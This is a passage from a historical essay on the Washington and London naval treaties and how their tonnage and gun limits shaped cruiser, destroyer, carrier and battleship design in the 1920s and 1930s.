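A designer working to the limit had to satisfy one condition:

hull + machinery + guns and ammunition + armour + crew and stores ≤ 10,000 tons

The treaty measured ships without their fuel, so a navy could give a cruiser a long range while adding little to its treaty tonnage, as long as the hull had room for the tanks. This suited the United States, which had few bases abroad. *Pensacola*, the first American treaty cruiser, measured 9,100 tons by the treaty's standard and about 11,500 fully loaded.

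Guns, engines and armour all had to fit within the 10,000-ton limit. *Pensacola*'s designers gave her ten 8-inch guns, two more than a British Kent-class cruiser, and a speed of 32.5 knots, which required engines of 107,000 horsepower. The power a ship needs rises roughly with the cube of her speed, so 29.5 knots would have required only about 80,000 horsepower, and the engines could have been about a quarter smaller. The designers kept the speed and the guns, so they had to save weight on armour.

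Her side armour was 2.5 to 4 inches thick, her deck armour was 1 to 1.75 inches, and parts of her gun turrets had only three-quarters of an inch. This was no thicker than the armour on cruisers with 6-inch guns, and it could not protect her from the 8-inch shells of a similar ship. The navy at first classed her as a light cruiser because she had so little armour.

She also came out 900 tons below the limit. A designer has to estimate a ship's weight long before anyone can measure it, and a ship that turned out too heavy would break the treaty. The Americans saved weight wherever they could, partly by welding the hull. They saved more than they needed to, and could have used the 900 tons for armour. Designers in some other countries exceeded the limit, sometimes deliberately.

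*Pensacola* also rolled badly, and she was top-heavy because her designers had put the heavier three-gun turrets above the two-gun ones. The next class, Northampton, had nine guns in three equal turrets and a higher hull forward.

British designers also chose speed over armour. Replying to critics in Papers Past's *New Cruisers*, the British naval journalist Archibald Hurd explained that a fast, zigzagging ship was harder to torpedo and that her guns would keep destroyers and submarines at a distance. Speed and guns were not much help against another treaty cruiser, which could be just as fast and had guns of the same size. In 1931 a critic writing for the U.S. Naval Institute thought that such ships "cannot long survive contact with each other". He also noticed that newer designs were giving up some speed for protection, and doubted whether they could still catch the light cruisers they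 were supposed to hunt.

### Destroyers and submarines

The limits of 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns also applied to destroyers and submarines. These ships were normally so far below the limits that designers could make them bigger, faster or more heavily armed almost as they pleased.

Japan did so with the Fubuki class of destroyers, which it began in 1926. They displaced about 1,700 tons and had six 5-inch guns in enclosed mountings, nine tubes for 24-inch torpedoes and a design speed of 38 knots. British destroyers of the late 1920s displaced about 1,350 tons and had four 4.7-inch guns in open mountings. Japan built 20 Fubukis and four more to a modified design. Its navy expected to meet a larger American battle fleet and hoped to weaken it with torpedo attacks before the main battle, so good destroyers partly made up for the battleships the treaty did not let Japan build.

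Douglas quotes an American officer, Captain Dudley Knox, who worried soon after the conference that the failure to limit submarines might have cancelled the benefits of limiting battleships and carriers. Douglas adds that limits on the big ships made the unlimited classes more valuable in combat. The U.S. Naval Institute critic argued that treaty cruisers gave navies a further reason to build destroyers, because the cruisers were large enough to be worth attacking with torpedoes. He expected destroyers to reach 1,800 tons and 40 knots before long.

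France's submarine *Surcouf*, laid down in 1927 and completed in 1934, was an odder case. She displaced about 2,900 tons on the surface by the treaty's measure and carried a small seaplane in a hangar. Her watertight turret held two 8-inch guns, the largest the treaty allowed on anything smaller than a capital ship. The ordinary French ocean-going submarine of the period was about half her size and had one 3.9-inch gun. France intended *Surcouf* to attack merchant ships far from home, a use of submarines that Balfour had predicted in 1921 and Sarraut had denied. But France planned only three of this type and finished one, and no other navy hurried to copy her.

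### Did the ceiling become the standard?

Earl Jellicoe, the admiral who had costed a Pacific fleet in 1919, came to think that the cruiser limit had backfired. By fixing it at 10,000 tons, he said, the conference had made nearly every cruiser in the British navy obsolete and forced all future cruisers to be that size. His remarks, which Papers Past prints alongside Hurd's reply, imply an argument with three premises:

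1. The limit was higher than the size of most existing cruisers.
2. The treaty did not limit the number of cruisers, so a navy that built each one to the maximum did not have to give up any others.
3. A smaller cruiser would lose a fight with one of the maximum size.

If all three are true, the first navy to build 10,000-ton cruisers makes its rivals' smaller ones a poor investment, and the rivals have to follow.

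Hurd denied that existing cruisers were smaller than the limit. He pointed out that before the war Britain had 38 large cruisers with an average displacement of over 11,000 tons. Some were as large as 14,600 tons and carried 9.2-inch guns. He concluded that all 38 were bigger than the treaty allowed, which does not follow from an average. More importantly, these were armoured cruisers, which navies no longer wanted. As the U.S. Naval Institute critic explained, the war had shown that they were too slow to catch light cruisers and too weak to fight battlecruisers. Navies were still building mostly light cruisers of between 4,000 and 7,500 tons, with guns of about 6 inches. Jellicoe was right that the limit was high compared with these ships.

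Hurd also gave figures to show that there was no race in numbers. By his count, the main naval powers had 289 cruisers built or building in 1914 and 185 in 1926. But Germany and Austria-Hungary, which had lost the war, had 53 fewer cruisers between them, and Britain had 65 fewer. Japan's total had risen from 23 to 39 and America's from 25 to 37. The figures therefore do not show that Japan and the United States were restraining themselves, and they do not address Jellicoe's point about size.

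The premise about numbers is true of the treaty but leaves out money. A navy without a total limit still has a budget, and a large cruiser takes more of it. Britain wanted many cruisers and could not afford 70 of the largest kind, so it designed *York* and *Exeter* at 8,400 tons with six guns each. But they were only two ships out of 15, and Britain had already started at least 11 larger ones. A budget is also a weaker restraint than a treaty total, because a government can increase it when a rival builds more.

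People disagreed at the time about whether a smaller cruiser would lose. An 8-inch shell weighed about 250 pounds and a 6-inch shell about 100. The U.S. Naval Institute critic estimated that a 6-inch gun could fire two to three times as fast, so it would fire 200 to 300 pounds of shell for every 250 from the 8-inch gun. He thought a light cruiser with nine to twelve 6-inch guns would win at close range, but getting close would be difficult because the 8-inch gun could do damage from further away. A country's position also mattered. He thought Britain, with bases along the main trade routes, could use 6,500-ton cruisers efficiently, while the United States needed ships of at least 9,000 tons to carry enough fuel.

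But the argument works as long as navies believed the premise, and they generally did. Braisted writes that both the General Board and the British regarded the 10,000-ton, 8-inch cruiser as second in importance only to the capital ship. Even the critic, who doubted that it was worth the money, thought every navy needed it, because it was the most powerful ship allowed in its class and other countries had it.

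A different objection is that cruisers would have reached 10,000 tons anyway. In a 1939 article for the U.S. Naval Institute, a writer blamed the growth of warships on countries trying to outdo their neighbours. Battleships had grown from around 10,000 tons at the start of the century to almost 50,000 in the designs that followed the war, before any treaty limited them, and cruisers had grown in proportion. The General Board's wish for thirty 10,000-ton cruisers in 1920 is better evidence, because it concerns cruisers of this size just before the treaty. Friedman, as *AHC/WI* quotes him, adds that German officers set out requirements in 1917 for a foreign-service cruiser with eight 6.7- or 7.5-inch guns, and that Japan had already announced four cruisers of over 7,000 tons.

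This makes it likely that the United States would have built ships of about this size without the treaty, and that other navies' cruisers would have become larger than they had been in the war. But it does not explain why four other navies arrived at 10,000 tons within six months of each other. Japan first planned ships of about 7,000 tons, and it laid down two more of 7,100 tons in January and February 1924. That October it began the 10,000-ton Myoko class. France and Italy had smaller needs than Britain or the United States, but they also went straight to the maximum. Because of the treaty, every navy knew how large its rivals' best cruisers could be, and had little reason to plan for anything smaller.

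The premises are still incomplete, because they would also apply to destroyers. The treaty limited destroyers to 10,000 tons too and did not limit their number, and a 1,700-ton destroyer would certainly lose to a 10,000-ton ship. Yet nobody built 10,000-ton destroyers, because a destroyer has to be cheap enough to build in large numbers and small enough to risk in a torpedo attack. A size limit becomes the standard size only if it is close to the size navies would find useful, as it was for cruisers in 1922.

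Hurd was probably right that without the treaty the new cruisers would have been larger still. A designer could not fit ten 8-inch guns, 32.5 knots and proper protection into 10,000 tons, so *Pensacola* had thin armour. The Baltimore class, which the United States began in 1941 after the treaty limits had lapsed, had nine 8-inch guns, like the Northampton class, but displaced about 13,600 tons. The 1922 limit therefore made the ordinary new cruiser bigger in most navies but kept the biggest ones smaller than their designers wanted.

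## Adding a total for cruisers, 1927 to 1930

By 1927, Hughes's method of stopping at existing strength no longer suited cruisers, because the United States had too few. Apart from the ten ships of its Omaha class, finished in the early 1920s, most of its modern cruisers existed only in plans, while Britain's were at sea or under construction. The Americans therefore had to build more cruisers to reach equality at any level Britain would accept. Ramsay MacDonald, who became British prime minister in 1929, told the American ambassador that most American cruiser strength was "in a programme; ours is on the water" (Hall 1982, *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936*).

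### The figures at Geneva

President Calvin Coolidge invited the other four naval powers to a conference on the smaller classes of warship. France and Italy declined, so only the United States, Britain and Japan negotiated at the conference, which opened in Geneva on 20 June 1927.

The Americans proposed one total for all cruisers and left each navy free to divide it into ships of up to 10,000 tons. The British wanted tighter limits on each ship and offered no total. Their opening scheme, printed in Hansard (1927), would have held cruisers to 7,500 tons and 6-inch guns. The British would have applied the 5:5:3 ratio only to the 10,000-ton ships with 8-inch guns. Japan proposed totals based on existing fleets and current programmes.

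The two sides had prepared their plans without consulting each other, and the figures changed repeatedly over six weeks. The table is based on Hall, and on Braisted for the Japanese share of the American plan.

| Proposal | United States and Britain, each | Japan | What it covered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| American, 20 June | 250,000 to 300,000 tons | 150,000 to 180,000 tons | Cruisers |
| American, 5 July | Up to 400,000 tons | Not stated | Cruisers, including 25 American ships of 10,000 tons |
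| British, 6 July | 70 ships for Britain | Not stated | Cruisers |
| British-Japanese draft, mid-July | 500,000 tons | 325,000 tons | Cruisers and destroyers |
| British, late July | 590,000 tons | 385,000 tons | Cruisers, destroyers and submarines |

Britain said it needed 70 cruisers, 25 to work with the battle fleet and 45 to protect trade. The Admiralty, which ran the British navy, reckoned that 12 of the 45 would be refitting or refuelling at any time. The other 33 would give about one ship for every 2,500 miles of an 80,000-mile network of trade routes. The Admiralty regarded this need as absolute, meaning that it would not fall if other navies became smaller. Estimates of the 70 ships' total tonnage ranged from 462,000 to about 600,000, and the upper estimate was about twice the highest figure in the American opening plan.

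Hall doubts the strategic case because submarines had come much closer than surface raiders to starving Britain in the First World War, and destroyers were the defence against submarines. Britain was also arguing for small cruisers with 6-inch guns after laying down more than a dozen large ones with 8-inch guns, so American suspicion was understandable.

### Why a tonnage figure did not settle the matter

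Time's *Limitations Deadlock* reported during the conference that Britain and the United States had agreed on 450,000 tons of cruisers but not on how to divide them between ships of different sizes. Hall and Braisted, who had the official records, both put the highest American offer at 400,000 tons. At either figure, the two countries would still have disagreed over sizes.

Suppose both countries had accepted 400,000 tons. The United States could have built its 25 large cruisers for 250,000 tons and used the other 150,000 for smaller ones. Britain would have had to average about 5,700 tons a ship to build the 70 cruisers it wanted. If it had kept 12 ships of 10,000 tons, the other 58 could have averaged only about 4,800. Britain would then have had the same tonnage as the United States but fewer than half as many of the most powerful ships. If it had built only 10,000-ton ships, it would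 have had 40 cruisers, 30 fewer than it wanted.

British delegates therefore argued that under a single total, the largest permitted cruiser would become the standard one. They wanted two sub-classes, with a strict limit on the larger type. The Americans objected that small cruisers had too short a range. Braisted adds that Britain had five times as many large merchant ships that could be converted to cruisers as the United States had. These ships could carry 6-inch guns, so banning heavier guns would have reduced the American navy's advantage over them.

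The British-Japanese draft was meant as a compromise between the two sides. It combined cruisers and destroyers in one total and limited 8-inch cruisers to 12 for Britain and eight for Japan. The British cabinet rejected it, and the delegates returned from London with a proposal to limit new small cruisers to 6,000 tons and 6-inch guns. Hugh Gibson, who led the American delegation, refused to give up the 8-inch gun on new ships but thought any difficulties with the other terms could be overcome.

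Allen Dulles, the American legal adviser, then suggested an escape clause. A country that felt threatened by another's shipbuilding could reconvene the conference and, if that failed, leave the treaty after a year's notice. Lord Cecil, one of the two chief British delegates, wanted the clause to apply whenever any country planned to build cruisers with guns above 6 inches. The British cabinet rejected even this, the conference ended without agreement on 4 August, and Cecil resigned.

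In 1928 Britain and France worked out a compromise that would have limited cruisers with 8-inch guns, which the Americans wanted, without limiting the smaller ones Britain preferred. The United States refused, and in February 1929 Congress authorised 15 more large cruisers.

### The yardstick

In April 1929, under the new president, Herbert Hoover, Gibson instead proposed that the powers agree on a formula to convert cruisers of different size, age and gun calibre into one unit. Under this formula, soon known as the yardstick, an American fleet with more large cruisers could count as equal to a British fleet with more tons and more ships.

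Gibson told a British official privately that the formula was ready in the president's safe. Time reported that he was willing to show it in confidence to any government that asked, but that neither Britain nor Japan had asked. Hall found no justification for Gibson's claim. The navy's General Board received its first request for a yardstick on 31 May, more than a month after the speech, and replied that a formula for combat value was improbable.

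Henry Stimson, the secretary of state, said in a telegram of 11 July 1929 that the yardstick should count displacement, guns and age and leave out protection, speed and living conditions (U.S. State Department, *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Great Britain (Dawes)*, 1929). He did not expect it to be "a mathematical nicety". In another telegram later that month, also published by the State Department, he proposed a new 10,000-ton cruiser with 8-inch guns as the standard. Other cruisers would count for less according to their age and guns, but he left the size of these discounts to be settled later.

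In its simplest form, the calculation would have been:

value of a ship = displacement × age factor × gun factor

Braisted gives some of the factors that American officers suggested. Admiral Hilary Jones, who had been the naval delegate at Geneva, valued a 6-inch gun at 0.96 of an 8-inch gun, because it fired faster and was as effective at normal battle ranges. He thought a cruiser at the end of its 20-year life was worth 60 per cent of its original value, while the General Board thought it was worth 50 per cent. On these figures, a new 7,000-ton cruiser with 6-inch guns would count as 6,720 tons. At 20 years old, it would count as 4,032 tons by Jones's estimate and 3,360 tons by the Board's.

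Jones's gun factor was too close to one to solve the problem. In August the Americans were trying to treat 300,000 tons of their cruisers as equal to 330,000 British tons. Britain planned to have a little under 190,000 tons in ships with smaller guns, so a 4 per cent discount would have taken less than 8,000 tons off its total. The American total would have shrunk too, because the ten Omahas also had 6-inch guns. Most of the 30,000-ton difference therefore had to come from adjusting for the ships' age.

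But a discount for age depends on when each country replaces its ships. At the end of August, MacDonald raised the number of new cruisers Britain would build by 1936 from seven to 14. The number of ships in the fleet stayed the same and its tonnage rose by only 9,000, to 339,000, but its value under the yardstick would have risen by more because the ships would be newer. Stimson threatened to reconsider the whole arrangement. Even if the two fleets had been equal in 1936, they would have stayed equal only if both countries replaced ships at a similar rate.

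On 11 September, Hoover summoned the General Board to the White House. The Board wanted 21 large cruisers, the ten Omahas and eight new 6-inch cruisers, for a total of 339,000 tons, exactly matching the British. Hoover told the admirals to apply a yardstick. They conceded that counting age might reduce the eight new ships to five, and counting guns as well might reduce them to four. But they would not accept the result as a measure of parity, and they later settled with Stimson on five new ships and a total of 315,000 tons.

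Hall concludes that the yardstick had become a way to justify a settlement rather than a basis for one. The bargaining supports this view. In June, Gibson told the British that each side could state its minimum and the formula could be made to fit. In August, MacDonald complained that he had still not seen the formula the Americans were using.

A better formula probably would not have helped. In 1930 testimony on the resulting treaty, recorded in the U.S. Senate's *London Naval Treaty of 1930* (1930), Rear Admiral Jehu Chase denied that anyone could compute fighting strength exactly. He thought it fair to give each navy equal tonnage to use as it wished. Admiral William Pratt replied that a fleet's combat strength could be measured, but only if the calculation left out trade routes, bases and merchant ships. These were the main reasons the British and American navies wanted different cruisers.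 A 6-inch cruiser was more useful to Britain, which had bases to refuel it, than to the United States, so no single number could be right for both.

By September the Americans wanted 21 cruisers with 8-inch guns, and the British would accept 18. Britain's main worry was Japan, which was asking for 70 per cent of the American figure. At that ratio, the 23 ships the Americans had proposed at one stage would have entitled Japan to 16, when Britain planned to have only 15. With 18 American ships, Japan's share would be 12 or 13. The Spectator's *The Formula of Parity* (1929) called the emerging "parity" a fiction, but one that did not matter if countries kept the peace.

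### The London Treaty of 1930

The five naval powers met in London in January 1930. The General Board still opposed accepting fewer than 21 large cruisers unless the total for all cruisers fell to 250,000 tons. The American delegation overruled it and accepted 18. Jones, who was in London as an adviser, disowned the plan, but other officers disagreed. Captain Van Keuren, a specialist in ship design, thought the treaty cruiser with 8-inch guns was an artificial type with too little armour, and that two or more cruisers with 6-inch guns could get close enough to beat one. Admirals Yarnell and Hepburn wanted 6-inch guns on a 10,000-ton ship.

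The treaty, signed on 22 April, divided cruisers into two sub-classes by whether their guns exceeded 6.1 inches (155 millimetres), the calibre France already used in its light cruisers. The totals, from the text on NavWeaps, limited the tonnage of completed ships on 31 December 1936. They bound only the United States, the British Empire and Japan, because France and Italy could not agree on a ratio.

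| Class | United States | British Empire | Japan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cruisers with guns above 6.1 inches | 180,000 tons, 18 ships | 146,800 tons, 15 ships | 108,400 tons, 12 ships |
| Cruisers with guns of 6.1 inches or less | 143,500 tons | 192,200 tons | 100,450 tons |
| All cruisers | 323,500 tons | 339,000 tons | 208,850 tons |
| Destroyers | 150,000 tons | 150,000 tons | 105,500 tons |
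| Submarines | 52,700 tons | 52,700 tons | 52,700 tons |

The British and Japanese limits for cruisers with 8-inch guns match the tonnage each navy already had or was building. Britain's 13 cruisers of 10,000 tons and two of 8,400 add up to 146,800 tons. Japan's eight of 10,000 and four of 7,100 add up to 108,400. So these two navies could add no more, while the United States could continue building up to 18, five fewer than it had planned.

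The treaty also set a rate for exchanging 8-inch cruisers for 6-inch ones. The United States could build 15,166 tons of 6-inch cruisers in place of each of its last three 8-inch cruisers. If it exchanged all three, it would have 15 large cruisers, as Britain did, and a cruiser total of 338,998 tons, two tons short of Britain's. The negotiators almost certainly worked backwards from equal tonnage, since without those three ships the American total would have been 45,500 tons below the British one, and a third of that, rounded down, is 15,166. By Jones's gun factor, 10,000 tons of 8-inch cruisers would have been worth only about 10,400 tons of 6-inch cruisers.

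Japan was allowed 60 per cent of the American tonnage in 8-inch cruisers, 70 per cent in smaller cruisers and destroyers, and the same tonnage in submarines. The United States also agreed to delay its last three 8-inch cruisers, so it could complete only 16 by the end of 1936. Japan's 108,400 tons of 8-inch cruisers came to nearly 68 per cent of the tonnage of those 16 ships. The navy secretary, Charles Adams, told the Senate that the delay was a compromise with Japan's demand for 70 per cent.

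To keep the classes apart, the treaty defined a destroyer as a surface warship of no more than 1,850 tons with guns no larger than 5.1 inches. Only 16 per cent of a country's destroyer tonnage could be in ships above 1,500 tons. Japan's 24 large Fubuki-type destroyers already exceeded its share of 16,880 tons. Japan could keep them but could not build more above 1,500 tons, and the class it began in 1931 was officially about 1,400 tons. The submarine limits, which were meant for all five powers, were 2,000 tons and 5.1-inch guns, with exceptions for three larger submarines per country and for France's *Surcouf*.

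A navy could transfer tonnage between destroyers and cruisers with smaller guns, up to a tenth of the total for the class receiving it. It could not transfer any into the 8-inch class. An escalator clause let the three countries raise their totals if shipbuilding by another country, such as France or Italy, threatened the security of one of them.

The treaty set no new size limit for cruisers with the smaller guns, so they could still be up to 10,000 tons. Britain had asked for a limit of 7,500 tons at Geneva and then for 6,000. Pratt told the Senate that he had never agreed to a 7,000-ton ship, and he counted keeping the 10,000-ton limit as one of the advantages of the bargain.

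### The large 6-inch cruisers

Japan had used up its allowance of 8-inch cruisers, so any new cruiser had to carry guns of 6.1 inches or less. In October 1931 it laid down *Mogami*, the first of four ships with fifteen 6.1-inch guns each, in five triple turrets. *Mogami* entered service in 1935 at a declared 8,500 tons, well below its true weight. At that figure the four ships used 34,000 tons, about a third of Japan's total tonnage limit for cruisers with guns of 6.1 inches or less.

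A ship like this could fight an 8-inch cruiser. Fifteen 6-inch guns would fire 3,000 to 4,500 pounds of shell in the time ten 8-inch guns took to fire 2,500, by the U.S. Naval Institute critic's estimates of shell weight and rate of fire. The 8-inch ship would still have the advantage at long range and against thick armour.

The Japanese designers had also made sure the ships could take heavier guns later. After the treaties expired, Japan turned four ships of the smaller-gun class into 8-inch cruisers by replacing the five turrets on each ship with new ones holding two 8-inch guns. It could not have done this with 6,000-ton ships.

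The United States answered with the Brooklyn class, ships of about 9,700 tons with fifteen 6-inch guns. It laid down seven in 1934 and 1935, and they entered service in 1937 and 1938. It built seven because the ten Omahas took up 70,500 of the 143,500 tons the treaty allowed, which left 73,000, enough for seven ships of up to 10,000 tons. It laid down two similar ships in December 1936.

*Mogami* was only part of the reason for the Brooklyns. American officers had wanted large cruisers for their range since before the Washington conference, and Yarnell and Hepburn had favoured this combination of size and guns more than a year before Japan began *Mogami*. *Mogami*'s battery probably influenced the choice of 15 guns.

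The British case is clearer, because Britain had wanted small cruisers all along. The treaty let it complete 91,000 tons of replacement cruisers by the end of 1936, not counting ships already under construction. That was 6,500 tons for each of the 14 ships MacDonald had planned, so Britain began with ships of about 7,000 tons with eight 6-inch guns and others of about 5,200 tons with six. After learning about *Mogami*, it laid down the first of the Town class in October 1934, a ship of 9,100 tons with twelve 6-inch guns. It had begun ten Towns by the end of 1936, the last two of about 10,000 tons, and the first entered service in 1937.

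These ships used up tonnage that Britain needed to build enough cruisers. To have the 50 that MacDonald had agreed to, it needed 35 of the smaller-gun type, and its 192,200 tons allowed an average of about 5,500 tons each. The same tonnage would provide only 21 ships of 9,100 tons. In the 1920s a navy that built larger cruisers was limited only by its budget, but now every large cruiser also reduced the tonnage left for its other cruisers.

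The London totals stopped the competition in 8-inch cruisers among the three navies. Britain and Japan laid down no more while the treaty was in force, and the United States kept to 18. But all three went on building big cruisers with smaller guns, because the treaty limited that type by total tonnage and left the 10,000-ton ceiling on each ship unchanged.

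## Ships designed around the definitions

The Brooklyn class had 6-inch guns because the London treaty counted any cruiser with guns above 6.1 inches against a separate allowance, which the United States had already committed. This was legal. A navy avoids a limit by building a ship that falls outside the rule, one the treaty would permit even if every other party had its exact plans. It breaches the limit if the ship exceeds it, whatever figures the navy declares. Japan did both with *Mogami*, giving it guns exactly at the 6.1-inch limit and declaring a false tonnage. In a few other cases, the parties agreed on the facts but disagreed about what the treaty meant.

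### What standard displacement counted

The treaty text in Papers Relating to the Foreign Relations of the United States defines standard displacement as the weight of a complete ship with everything it would carry in war, including crew, ammunition, food, drinking water and stores. The definition excludes only fuel and reserve feed water (spare water for the boilers), so no ship ever went to sea in this condition.

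The treaty could instead have counted half, two-thirds or all of each ship's fuel. Naval Gazing reports that the American delegates objected because their ships had to cross the Pacific, whereas Italian ships, for example, could stay in the Mediterranean. Suppose two navies each built a 10,000-ton cruiser, one needing 2,500 tons of fuel and the other 1,200. If all the fuel counted, the first navy would have 7,500 tons left for the rest of the ship and the second would have 8,800. With fuel left out, both would have 10,000. The long-range ship would still be slightly weaker, because her fuel tanks and the extra hull around them counted. Britain had a similar interest in leaving fuel out because it had a worldwide empire to protect, and some accounts credit the British with the argument.

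The rule also affected protection against torpedoes. Battleships of the period had layers of compartments along their sides below the waterline, some empty and some full of liquid, with at least one armoured wall. According to NavWeaps, the liquid could be the ship's fuel, and the crew could replace it with sea water as they burned it. The treaty did not count the weight of this liquid, even though it helped protect the ship.

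Britain went further with *Nelson* and *Rodney*. Each ship had an empty outer compartment and, behind it, a space that the crew could fill with water. The designers expected the whole arrangement to withstand a 750-pound charge. Naval Gazing's *G3 and Nelson* says that filling the spaces added 2,870 tons, made the ship float 23 inches deeper and slowed it by about a third of a knot. The British argued that this water was not part of the ship's standard load and so did not count. They also tried to hide the arrangement from the other powers, but most of them noticed it.

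*Nelson* measured about 33,500 tons by the treaty's standard. Counting the water would have brought the ship to more than 36,000 tons, over the 35,000-ton limit.

The treaty does not clearly settle whether Britain was right. Its definition mentions drinking water for the crew but not water used as protection, which supports the British reading. But it also covers equipment "of every description" intended for use in war, and the crew would certainly have wanted the spaces full in a battle. When the powers wrote a separate definition for submarines in 1930, they excluded "ballast water of any kind" but left the definition for surface ships unchanged. Britain's secrecy suggests that it was not sure the other powers would accept its reading.

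### What the treaty did not measure

A country building a new capital ship had to tell the other parties the ship's tonnage, length, beam and draught, and the dates of keel-laying and completion. It did not have to tell them the ship's speed, armour thickness or quality, engine power, or anything about its fire control (the equipment that measures the distance to a target and works out where to aim). The treaty did not limit any of these in new ships.

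Better engineering could therefore produce a stronger ship of the same tonnage, and *Nelson*'s designers looked for ways to save weight throughout the ship. They put all three gun turrets close together in front of the bridge, so that the thickest armour had to cover only a short length of the hull. They used stronger steel, aluminium fittings and decks of fir instead of teak. They also gave the ship two propeller shafts instead of the four on other British battleships of the period.

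The weight saved helped the designers fit nine 16-inch guns and side armour up to 14 inches thick. But they had to accept a speed of 23 knots, compared with 32 for the much larger G3 design that the treaty had stopped. The light construction probably made damage worse when the guns fired towards the stern. The gun mountings were unreliable at first, partly because of the effort to save weight. Naval Gazing says the engineers had fixed most of the faults by the Second World War, more than a decade after the ships entered service.

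*Nelson* still came out about 1,500 tons under the limit, because her designers, like *Pensacola*'s, had saved more weight than they needed to.

### Three thousand tons for protection

The treaty limited improvements to the ships that navies kept. A country could rebuild an existing capital ship or carrier only to defend it against aircraft and submarines, and the work could add no more than 3,000 tons. The country could strengthen the decks against bombs or add bulges, which are extra compartments on the outside of the hull that make a torpedo explode further from the ship's interior. It could not alter the side armour or the "calibre, number or general type of mounting" of the main guns. France and Italy, however, could fit thicker armour and larger guns, up to 16 inches, and Britain could finish work on the armour of the battlecruiser *Renown*.

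This allowance did not count towards a country's total tonnage. If the United States had used all of it on the 18 capital ships it was to keep, its fleet would have grown by 54,000 tons, or about 10 per cent. Naval Gazing points out that thicker decks also helped against shells fired from long range, which fall steeply, although the delegates seem not to have realised this.

The United States also applied the clause to *Lexington* and *Saratoga*. In April 1922, the navy had a preliminary plan to convert a battlecruiser into a carrier of exactly 33,000 tons by the treaty's measure, according to the Naval Historical Center's *U.S. AirPlane Carriers No. 1 & 2*. The same plan lists the ship's normal displacement, an older measure that included some fuel, as 38,830 tons. But the navy could not make an effective carrier within 33,000 treaty tons, and the finished ships measured about 36,000. It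 argued that the extra 3,000 tons were protection against air and submarine attack and so fell under the allowance. For most of their careers, official lists showed the ships at 33,000 tons with an asterisk.

This was a strained reading of the clause, which covers "retained" ships and "existing tonnage". The treaty set the 33,000-ton limit specifically for conversions like these, and an allowance for improving old ships would not normally apply to a carrier that had never been to sea. But the hulls did already exist, and the asterisk at least showed that the figure needed explaining.

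This reading of the treaty gave the United States room for another carrier as well as two slightly larger ships. Counted at their real size, the pair would have left 63,000 tons for other carriers instead of 69,000. *Ranger*, *Yorktown* and *Enterprise* would have used all but 8,900 tons of that, leaving too little for the 14,700-ton *Wasp*.

### The quarrel over gun elevation

In 1924 Theodore Roosevelt Jr., who had helped draft Hughes's plan, was acting secretary of the navy. A congressional committee chairman asked about an allegation by W. D. Shearer, a former naval expert, that the true ratio of British, Japanese and American strength was 5:3:1. According to Roosevelt's list of the fleet's weaknesses, which Time printed, six battleships needed better deck protection, 13 needed better underwater protection and 13 needed longer-range guns. The treaty clearly allowed the navy to improve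 the decks and hulls, but it was unclear about the guns.

A naval gun fires further when it points higher, up to about 45 degrees. The guns on the older American ships could rise to only about 15 degrees, and raising them further meant altering the turrets and mountings. The navy department claimed that Britain had already done this. Hughes repeated the claim publicly but had to withdraw it in March 1923, after the British government told him it had not changed the elevation of any turret gun since the ships first entered service (New Zealand Herald, 1923).

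Hughes then argued against the navy. He did not think the treaty prohibited the work, but he expected other countries to copy it, which would defeat the treaty's spirit (Papers Past's *Gun Elevations*, a news report from April 1923). Britain thought the work breached the treaty. In July 1924 a minister told Parliament that the government had told the United States this and was now telling Japan (Hansard (1924)). Japan disagreed with Britain, according to a letter from Hughes that Papers Past's *Divergent Opinion* summarises.

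Each reading has some support in the text. The clause permits rebuilding only for defence against aircraft and submarines, and increasing gun range serves neither purpose. But its list of forbidden changes to the main guns does not include elevation, and a mounting that tilts further is arguably still the same general type. Much depends on whether altering a mounting counts as rebuilding the ship. The British reading seems slightly stronger, because the list most naturally reads as what a navy could not do while adding protection, rather than as a complete list of what the treaty prohibited.

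President Calvin Coolidge thought the legal question was beside the point. In *Excerpts of the President's News Conference*, Coolidge (1925) said of the right to raise the guns under a "technical construction" of the treaty, "Suppose we have; suppose we haven't". He believed that arms limitation depended on public support and that a country that kept undermining its treaties would eventually destroy them. He accepted that $8 million was not a large sum, but the work would take some years and the ships would soon be obsolete.

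Congress was less patient, and in January 1927 the House Naval Affairs Committee concluded that raising the guns on 13 battleships would not conflict even with the spirit of the treaty, though it left the decision to the president. It argued that foreign shipbuilding had upset the treaty ratios. The Poverty Bay Herald's *U.S.A. Sea Power* (1927) gave the expected range as about 24,000 yards for the older ships and 34,000 for *Oklahoma* and *Nevada*. By March Congress had passed a bill to spend $13.15 million on modernising those two (Otago Daily Times, 1927).

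*Nevada* and *Oklahoma* entered the dockyards that August and September. In December the House voted for the gun work, provided that Coolidge found it compatible with the treaty. The Spectator (1927) called this vote a bad sign for relations with Britain, and complained that the original American proposal had rested on the navy department's false belief that Britain had altered its guns. It also cited a *Manchester Guardian* report that British battleships did have some advantage between 21,000 and 24,000 yards, because their builders had given the guns a higher angle from the start.

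Coolidge must have given way, because the refits went ahead and raised the guns' maximum elevation to 30 degrees, according to Navypedia. The ships also received new engines, new boilers and stronger decks. At the end of 1927 the secretary of state, Frank Kellogg, denied that Britain had objected to the Americans raising their guns (New Zealand Herald's *Elevation of Guns* (1928)). His denial contradicts the minister's answer to Parliament in 1924, unless Kellogg meant only the latest proposal.

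Hughes was right that others would follow, although it took several years. Britain raised the guns of the battleship *Warspite* to 30 degrees when it rebuilt her between 1934 and 1937, and Japan made similar changes to its own ships. But Coolidge's larger fear did not come true, at least not quickly. The powers signed another naval treaty in 1930, soon after *Nevada* and *Oklahoma* returned to service.

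### *Ryujo* and the 10,000-ton floor

The Washington treaty counted a ship as an aircraft carrier only if she exceeded 10,000 tons. If the floor is f, the tonnage that counted towards a country's total was:

counted tonnage = the sum of sᵢ for every carrier with sᵢ > f

A carrier of exactly 10,000 tons therefore didn't count toward the total, while one of 10,100 tons used 10,100, about an eighth of Japan's 81,000. By cutting 100 tons from the larger ship, a designer could save all 10,100 tons of that allowance.

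Japan laid down *Ryujo* in November 1929, planning a ship of about 7,900 tons with one hangar. To keep her weight down, the designers gave her a light hull with no armour except some plating beside the engines and magazines. During construction, the navy doubled the number of aircraft she was to carry, to 48, so the builders had to put a second hangar on top of the first.

The second hangar made the ship tall and top-heavy for her narrow hull, and she was barely stable in rough seas. She could store 48 aircraft but operate only 37 at a time. In 1934, a year after she entered service, the navy took her back into the dockyard to strengthen her keel and add ballast and bulges. A typhoon in September 1935 damaged her bridge and flight deck and flooded her hangar, and she needed more work. By 1936 she had grown to about 10,400 tons, which put her over the old floor she had been designed to stay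 under.

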